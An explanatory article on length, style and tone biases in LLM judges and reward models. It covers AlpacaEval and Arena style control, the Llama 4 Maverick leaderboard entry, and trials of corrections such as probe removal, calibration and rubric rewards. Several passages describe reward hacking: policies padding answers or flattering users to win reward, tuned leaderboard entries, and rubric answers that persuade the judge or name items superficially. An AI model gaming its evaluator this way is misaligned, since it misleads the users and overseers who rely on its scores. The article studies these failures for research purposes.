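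AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and outputs the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a prompt could easily change the win rate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers is 50% by definition. Telling it to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

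Their correction starts with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. The predicted probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$\sigma\!\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The θ terms represent the general strength of the two models. In the length term, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in their lengths, and φ measures how much that difference affects the verdicts. The tanh function levels off, so adding a thousand words to an answer that is already far longer than the other has little effect. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

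After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This average estimates what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

| Model | Length relative to baseline | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% | Up 5 |
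| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% | Up 20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best of 16 answers | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% | Down 8 |

Before the correction, the Snorkel model's win rate was more than twice that of the older GPT-4. Afterwards, GPT-4 was slightly ahead. The correction raised GPT-4's odds of winning from 0.19 to 0.43 and lowered the Snorkel model's from 0.54 to 0.43. Open models trained on preference data fell the most places in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the models' developers having exploited the judge's preference for length, deliberately or not.

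After the correction, asking for more or less detail changed the win rate less, with GPT-4 Turbo's ranging only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The corrected ranking also matched human votes on Chatbot Arena more closely. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour long answers, so the improvement, if real, probably means that the judge favoured length more than they did.

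A correction for length can create a new way to cheat. The researchers cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a regression with no penalty on the length coefficient φ attributed the failures to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. The published version penalises large values of φ, so it attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This reduced the altered answers' win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

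*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* can also be gamed without truncation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) used a small Llama model trained to obey length limits, and moved its length-corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. The paper argues that the right length is undefined for many prompts, and that a test should state the desired length in the instruction.

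Using one φ per model for all 805 instructions also creates a problem for judging instruction-following, because the regression treats extra length the same way whether the user asked for a full explanation or a single sentence. Setting the length term to zero removes the model's average gain from writing at length, but it doesn't penalize responses that exceed a length limit.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

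Chatbot Arena's operators, then called LMSYS, applied the same idea to human votes. Some users had wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four measures of style to the Bradley-Terry regression: the length of the answer in tokens and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The predicted probability that model A beats model B becomes

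$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

where β is a model's score, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers on one style feature, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters respond to it. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before normalising it. A 40-token answer therefore counts as much longer than a 20-token one, while 520 tokens barely differ from 500.

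Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models were equally strong, the one whose answers were one unit longer would win 56% of votes. Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time, a lead of 0.20 on the log-odds scale, and A's answers are always one unit longer. Subtracting the 0.249 that A gains from length puts it 0.05 behind B. The real regression estimates all the models and features together, but ranks change for the same reason.

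| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them. The small formatting coefficients may still understate how much voters care about layout, because the formula treats one list against none as the same difference as twenty lists against none. Movva and colleagues found that formatted answers on this site had a sizeable advantage at equal word counts.

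LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis is observational. An answer with step-by-step reasoning may be both longer and better, and the regression can then attribute some of the effect of quality to length. Style control may therefore penalise a model whose long answers deserved to win.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone to the analysis, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw figures don't account for differences between the models, and the post notes that newer models seemed more expressive than older ones. In the full regression, the coefficients for tone were small, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral. Length again had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, and the coefficient for emojis was practically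 zero.

Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests this is because some users ask the chatbot to insult them and then vote for the answer that does. In those cases, the harsh tone is what the user asked for. But the operators instructed the Gemini model to ignore the user's message when classifying tone, so the regression can't separate requested insults from unprovoked ones.

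### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

That same month, Meta released its Llama 4 models. The announcement, reproduced on Willison's blog, credited an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena. This put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who downloaded the public version found that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that the leaderboard version did.

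LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so people could read the answers themselves. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also changed its policies. In Meta's defence, LMArena had not specifically forbidden custom versions, and Meta had labelled the entry experimental, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But readers could not tell from the listing that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

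The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place under style control. It dropped further when LMArena also controlled for tone and emojis. When LMArena tested it, the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap between the two versions was much larger than the drop under style control. Either the tuning had improved more than style, or it had changed the style in ways that a count of tokens, headings, lists and bold passages doesn't capture. Meta never published the training details that would show which.

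*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers tested models privately on Arena and published only selected scores. This can inflate a ranking even if nobody tunes for style. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. If the versions differ in style, the same procedure selects the style that voters like best, much as best-of-n selection does with individual answers.

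LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the paper's factual claims. The paper put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8%, but LMArena put it at 40.9% and attributed the difference to the paper's omission of open-weight models such as Llama. This objection concerns which developers benefit from the site, not whether selective reporting inflates scores. In September 2025, LMArena began marking the score of a model first tested anonymously as preliminary until the model had collected enough votes after its public release.

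### How the boards handle style in 2026

Style still helps predict which answer wins. In February 2026, the blogger ascl1u analysed about 98,000 comparisons from an LMArena dataset using 11 simple measures of length, formatting and tone. A regression on these measures alone predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.656, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Some of this predictive power may reflect quality, since better models may also write in a more popular style.

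Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its other boards, such as those for images and video, have only one version. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently, and they made the ranking without style control the default for search while they studied this. This implies that the style-controlled ranking was the default elsewhere. It also shows a weakness of style control, because coefficients estimated on one kind of request may be wrong for another.

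Arena has since corrected for two biases unrelated to formatting. Since March 2026, it has turned some ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. In May, the operators added a term for each bias to the regression. They don't explain why voters favoured the same company's models. Voters may like answers that sound like the earlier turns, or a model may do better when it continues from answers written by another of its company's models.

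Other operators use similar methods. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (September 2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for answers' length, formatting and loading time.

Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, relies less on votes. It opened in June 2026 and draws on what users do, such as downloading a file, retrying a request or correcting the model. Its steerability score originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. In September, Arena changed the score so that a model also earns credit for needing no correction. This score comes closer than a vote between two answers to measuring whether a model did what the user asked. But some of the leaderboard's scores again depend on a learned evaluator. Arena had used simple rules to detect an agent's failed commands, but they counted correct tests as failures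 and missed real errors, so in October it replaced them with an LLM judge.

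## Trials of corrections and what their failures show

Every correction for a biased evaluator depends on a guess about what causes the bias. Training on new pairs makes sense if the bias comes from the data, and editing the model makes sense if the bias can be located inside it. How a correction succeeds or fails is therefore evidence about the cause.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

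Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to reduce the biases they had measured by changing the training data, a method called counterfactual augmentation. For each of their five features, they searched the reward models' training data for pairs in which neither answer had the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to exaggerate the feature, then paired the rewrite with the original preferred answer, so that only the rejected answer had the feature. They fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

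| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |
| Average (39.4% to 32.5%) | −6.9 |

The average gap in skew between reward models and people also halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The reward models' preference for all five features weakened, which is good evidence that the training pairs control these preferences. The models probably had not just learned to give GPT-4o's rewrites lower scores. Only the rejected response was a rewrite in training, but both versions were rewrites in the test, so penalizing rewrites would not have favored either one.

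Both increases are overcorrections. Before the fine-tuning, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and favored agreement slightly less than people did, so there was no excess to remove.

The earlier worked example shows how easily this happens. Among 100 original pairs, the longer answer wins 80, which gives length a weight of 1.39. Adding 20 pairs in which the longer answer always loses lowers the weight to 0.69, and adding 60 lowers it to zero. Adding 100 lowers it to −0.41, a bias against length. The right number of added pairs depends on how strong the original bias was, so developers have to measure that bias first.

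The new pairs also contain little information about prompts that call for the feature. If a user asks for a list, the winning answer probably has one, so the researchers' selection rule would exclude that pair.

### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, with each answer labelled the winner half the time. Scoring either answer higher is wrong half the time, so the training penalty is lowest when the scores are equal. In the worked example, adding one tie with answers of unequal length for every original pair lowers the weight on length from 1.39 to about 0.57 and the weight on the check from 0.85 to 0.77, so the check now outweighs length when the two disagree. More ties bring the weight on length closer to zero but never below it, whereas adding pairs in which the longer answer always loses can make it negative.

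Ties differ in how much they teach. For a log-linear policy trained with DPO, Moya and colleagues derive the gradient of a tie's loss as

$$g = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d,$$

where $d$ is the difference in spurious features between the two answers and $m$ is the gap between their implicit rewards, the scores that a DPO-trained policy in effect assigns. If the gap is already zero, the tie changes nothing. They therefore propose training on the ties with the largest gaps, which developers can find by running the model without knowing which features are spurious.

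They tested this on the hotel task from their earlier work and on a task where the safer of two answers is always right and usually contains more emojis. The test data reversed these correlations. With 500 ties chosen by gap, a small Llama model was right 92.1% of the time on hotels and 68.4% on the emoji task, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. On hotels, 300 ties chosen by gap did better than 750 chosen at random.

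These results support the theory that a model relies less on a feature when the data no longer link it to the preferred answer. But the researchers built the tasks themselves, so they could make exact ties, for example by changing a hotel's age, which they had defined as irrelevant. With ordinary answers, someone has to decide when two are equally good, and that depends on the instruction. A one-sentence answer about the tides and a 300-word explanation might tie when the user leaves the length open, but not when the user asks for one sentence. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

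### Making the score depend on the prompt

A reward model that ignores the prompt should improve when training makes the prompt matter more. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tested this by measuring how well an answer reflects its prompt. They trained a decoder, a simple model that reconstructs the prompt's embedding from a numerical representation of the answer. The decoder's error should be smaller when the answer reflects more of the prompt's meaning.

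The decoder learned from 20,000 prompts with four answers each, most of them from three different language models. Content shared by all four answers probably comes from the prompt, while style varies between writers. In 87.7% of 300 test pairs, the decoder had a smaller error for the original answer than for a longer or more flattering rewrite. When one answer had been preferred by people and the other rejected, its error identified the preferred one only 48.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so the error measures something that the preference labels do not.

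To use it in training, Lu and colleagues changed the Bradley-Terry penalty to

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r_{\text{win}}-r_{\text{lose}}+k\,(s_{\text{win}}-s_{\text{lose}})\big),$$

where $s$ is the decoder's error and $k$ sets its influence. When the winner reflects the prompt better, the added term is negative, and the reward model needs a wider gap in score to achieve the same penalty. In effect, it learns to deduct points from answers that stray from the prompt.

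For the on-topic test, the researchers made two long versions of each answer, one that kept to the question and one that drifted slightly from it. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, the same as chance, and the model with the new training did so 64.2% of the time. In a second test, the two versions differed only in length. The ordinary model scored one of the two lengths higher in about three-quarters of pairs, while the corrected model split 48 to 52. Both tests used only general helpfulness questions, from a set of about 100 pairs, so the figures are uncertain by roughly ten points.

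The 50.0% result is some of the most direct evidence that a reward model can fail to use the prompt. The correction raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8% but lowered accuracy on safety questions from 89.7% to 88.2%. For a smaller model, accuracy on safety questions fell from 83.2% to 79.1%. The right answer to a dangerous request is often a refusal, which can look off topic. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure may reward answers that are on topic but false.

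Staying on topic is also the easiest part of following an instruction. A 300-word explanation of the tides makes it obvious that the user asked about tides, even if the user wanted one sentence. Neither rewrite test included a length limit or a required format, so the results don't show whether the method would help with either.

### Removing a direction from the model

A bias may also correspond to a simple pattern in a reward model's internal activity. *One Bias After Another* tested this by removing such patterns, a method called probe removal.

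1. Collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in length. Here these were correct solutions to mathematics problems and their expanded versions.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record its hidden state, the list of numbers in the last layer from which the model computes the score.
3. Average the hidden states of the long answers and of the short answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, called the probe.
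4. Before scoring a new answer with hidden state $h$, subtract the part of $h$ that lies along the probe:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component. If the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, $w\cdot h$, the edit changes it by $-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)(p\cdot w)$. The size and sign of this change depend on how the model used the direction, so the same procedure can remove either a bonus or a penalty for length.

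After the edit, the correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for the old DeBERTa model. It rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, for Skywork-Llama-8B, which had given lower scores to long correct solutions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across the five reward models barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%, though the statistical test only ruled out a loss of more than five points. The researchers also used the edited models to choose the best of 64 answers. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval improved for four of the five models, and average accuracy on mathematics problems went from 62.1% to 62.8%. For AlpacaEval, however, the researchers fitted new probes to similar prompts instead of reusing the ones from mathematics.

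The confidence results show why the strength of the edit matters. The measure is again how well a reward model's preferred confidence label matches whether the model gets the question right.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other. The second model's preference for confident labels was stronger on questions the model could answer, so it was partly justified. The edit removed this useful signal along with the bias.

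The researchers could not use the method to make the reward models less likely to favour a user's wrong suggestion without making them less likely to favour a correct one or causing some other loss. This is what one would expect if the direction represents agreement itself, whether or not the user is right, since removing it would affect both cases. Length and hedging therefore look like biases with a simple internal form, unlike sycophancy.

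### Calibration and sparse edits

Post-hoc calibration adjusts a reward model's scores without changing the model. Developers fit a smooth curve of score against length over many answers, then subtract from each answer's score the curve's value at that length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares this with a fixed length penalty and with the paper's own method, which finds the neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text or one of three other style features, and sets them to their median values. The table shows the accuracy of FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2024, on RM-Bench.

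| Correction | Right answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration raised accuracy by 30 points in the comparisons where style is misleading, but only by reversing the bias. The corrected model prefers plain answers, and its overall accuracy is unchanged. The neuron edit had almost no effect on FsfairX, which is the main reason it avoided this trade-off. On RewardBench, calibration improved the same reward model's accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%, so whether calibration looks like a good correction depends on the test.

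A sparse autoencoder allows a narrower edit. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders that others had already trained on the reward models' underlying language model. They compared 500 answers with and without Markdown formatting, found the ten features that responded most reliably to the formatting, and set them to zero. One formatting feature they found responds to the asterisks that mark bold text. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the richer style, fell by 5.1 when the right answer did, and fell by 1.0 when the styles were equal.

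This looks much more like removing a bias than reversing it. But the edit doesn't transfer safely between models. Applying the features found in one reward model to another, Tulu, lowered its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the hidden states. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, and they concluded that sparse features are necessary. That conclusion is too strong, because they subtracted the same vector from every answer at several layers, even when the answer had no formatting. Probe removal subtracts only as much of the direction as each answer contains. It was applied once, at the last layer, and did little damage.

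Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, instead change only the final weights that turn the hidden state into a score, and choose which features to correct for each new dataset. Across five reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench comparisons in which the wrong answer has the richer style rose by an average of 8.3 points. That figure would also rise if the correction reversed the bias, as happened with calibration. More usefully, they trained policies with the corrected scores and report less padding and sycophancy at about the same quality, according to an LLM judge.

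### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this bias substitution, in which the policy becomes less reliant on one spurious feature and more reliant on another. To demonstrate it, they trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

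$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}.$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each run with four random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
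| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident, and its confidence predicted correctness less well. Its accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused these changes.

Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedging takes words and reward models tend to give it lower scores, so a policy under pressure to be brief can drop its hedges first without losing reward. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy. A model that writes less may also do less of the reasoning needed to reach the right answer, so part of the damage may come from brevity itself.

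The choice of reward model also matters, because Skywork-Llama-8B marked down long correct solutions in the matched-pair tests. On some prompts, the length penalty may therefore have added to an existing bias against length. The result is strong evidence that a length penalty can do harm that doesn't show up in the length figures, but weaker evidence about what happens when developers apply one to a reward model that favours padding.

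Shorter answers may also be more sycophantic. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which the author had behaved badly, according to other users. Answers that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because telling people they are wrong takes some explaining. A preference for brevity could therefore favour sycophancy, but in the training experiment the penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to the user.

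### Why a fixed test set cannot show that a correction worked

Most of the results above come from fixed test sets, where the evaluator scores existing answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a test set can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere. They classify a correction's effects by what happens to the trained policy.

| Change in the policy's true quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
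|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Under the earlier formula for a fully trained policy, a reward's effect depends on what the starting model tends to write, and a test set contains no information about that.

Suppose a correction takes 0.2 points off long answers, β is 0.1, and two starting models both write long answers half the time. Model A's long answers are padded versions of its short ones. Model B's long answers contain caveats that its short ones leave out, so the short ones state guesses as facts. In both cases, training raises the share of short answers from 50% to 88%. Model A then pads its answers less often, while model B states guesses as facts more often. Every score on the test set is the same in both cases, because the evaluator, the correction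 and the test set are the same.

Knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set would not help predict the outcome of a correction, because the policy will go on to write different answers. The proof extends this to anything measurable on the test set by constructing four starting models for which all such measurements are the same. The same correction leads to success in one model, success with a side effect in another, substitution in the third and overcorrection in the fourth.

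Tests that count only which answer scores higher also can't detect if a correction shrinks or stretches all the scores, because the rankings stay the same. Stretching the scores has the same effect on training as weakening the drift penalty, so the policy moves further from its starting point even though the evaluator's accuracy is unchanged.

The theorem shows that test scores can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do. Its four starting models are set in a simplified setting with normally distributed features. Training with an evaluator that does well on a good test set may still usually produce a better policy. As a practical counterexample, Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which training with the reward model that had the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

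### What evidence would show it

To tell the outcomes apart, developers have to compare what policies write under the old and the corrected scores. They start from the same model and either train it briefly with each version of the evaluator or use each version to pick the best of several answers. They then measure the true quality of the results, for example accuracy on questions with known answers, and check whether any other spurious feature has changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with two unrelated starting models.

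They also prove that this evidence is sufficient, though this half of the result nearly restates the definitions, since they define the outcomes by these same two measurements. In practice, both measurements are hard to obtain. True quality is difficult to measure on open questions. A check covers only the features on its list, and OpenAI would not have listed goblins before somebody noticed them.

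Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting these biases and found none that reported all the necessary evidence. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method. Twelve others found that the policy improved but did not check a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality. None measured confidence in the policy's answers, though a length penalty is likely to affect it. Many of the corrections may have worked, but the published evidence cannot rule out side effects.

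Their new test of post-hoc calibration shows that a correction can succeed on the measure it targets and still leave reward models biased. Over all AlpacaEval answers together, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But developers choose between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newer reward models preferred shorter answers after calibration, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. On mathematics problems, the same four became more biased towards long answers. A single curve fitted across all prompts can remove the overall trend and still be wrong for most individual prompts.

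Probe removal did better in this comparison, improving quality for four of the five reward models and reducing it for one. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison had also developed the method, so they had no obvious reason to look for a bad result.

### Checklists and rubrics as rewards

Except for strengthening the prompt, all these corrections start from a feature that the evaluator should not reward, whereas a checklist or rubric starts from what it should. If the user asks for one sentence, "one sentence" is an item on the list, and nobody has to decide in advance whether length is good or bad.

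A rubric that names the target can still favor the wrong answer if it only adds up its items. In the earlier tides example, a rubric with five equal items gave the long explanation 0.8 and the single sentence 0.6, even though the long explanation broke the limit. The obvious fix is to make the limit a gate, so that an answer that breaks it scores zero. The long explanation then gets 0, and the single sentence gets 0.5 because it covers two of the four remaining items.

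The result now depends on whether the judge detects the broken limit. If it does with probability $q$, the long explanation scores $1-q$ on average, because it satisfies all four remaining items. The single sentence scores higher only if $q$ is above 0.5. With a β of 0.1, full training against a judge that detects 90% of violations would divide the odds of the long explanation by about 55. If the judge detects only 40%, training would multiply those odds by 2.7.

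Real judges fall on both sides of this threshold. A rough calculation from the scores that Wen and colleagues report for IF-RewardBench suggests that Gemini-3-Pro caught about 60% of broken constraints and Qwen-3-32B about 24%. A list of criteria therefore helps only to the extent that the judge can apply it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates that rubric rewards can also be hacked. An answer that persuades the judge to pass a rubric item gets the same reward as one that satisfies the item. An answer can also satisfy an item such as "mentions the Sun" by including the word without explaining anything. The proof about fixed test sets also applies to rubrics, because Lamparth and colleagues state it for any single numerical reward, including one based on a rubric.

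If a program counted the sentences, the judge would not have to check the one-sentence limit, but the judge's biases could still affect the marks for the other items.
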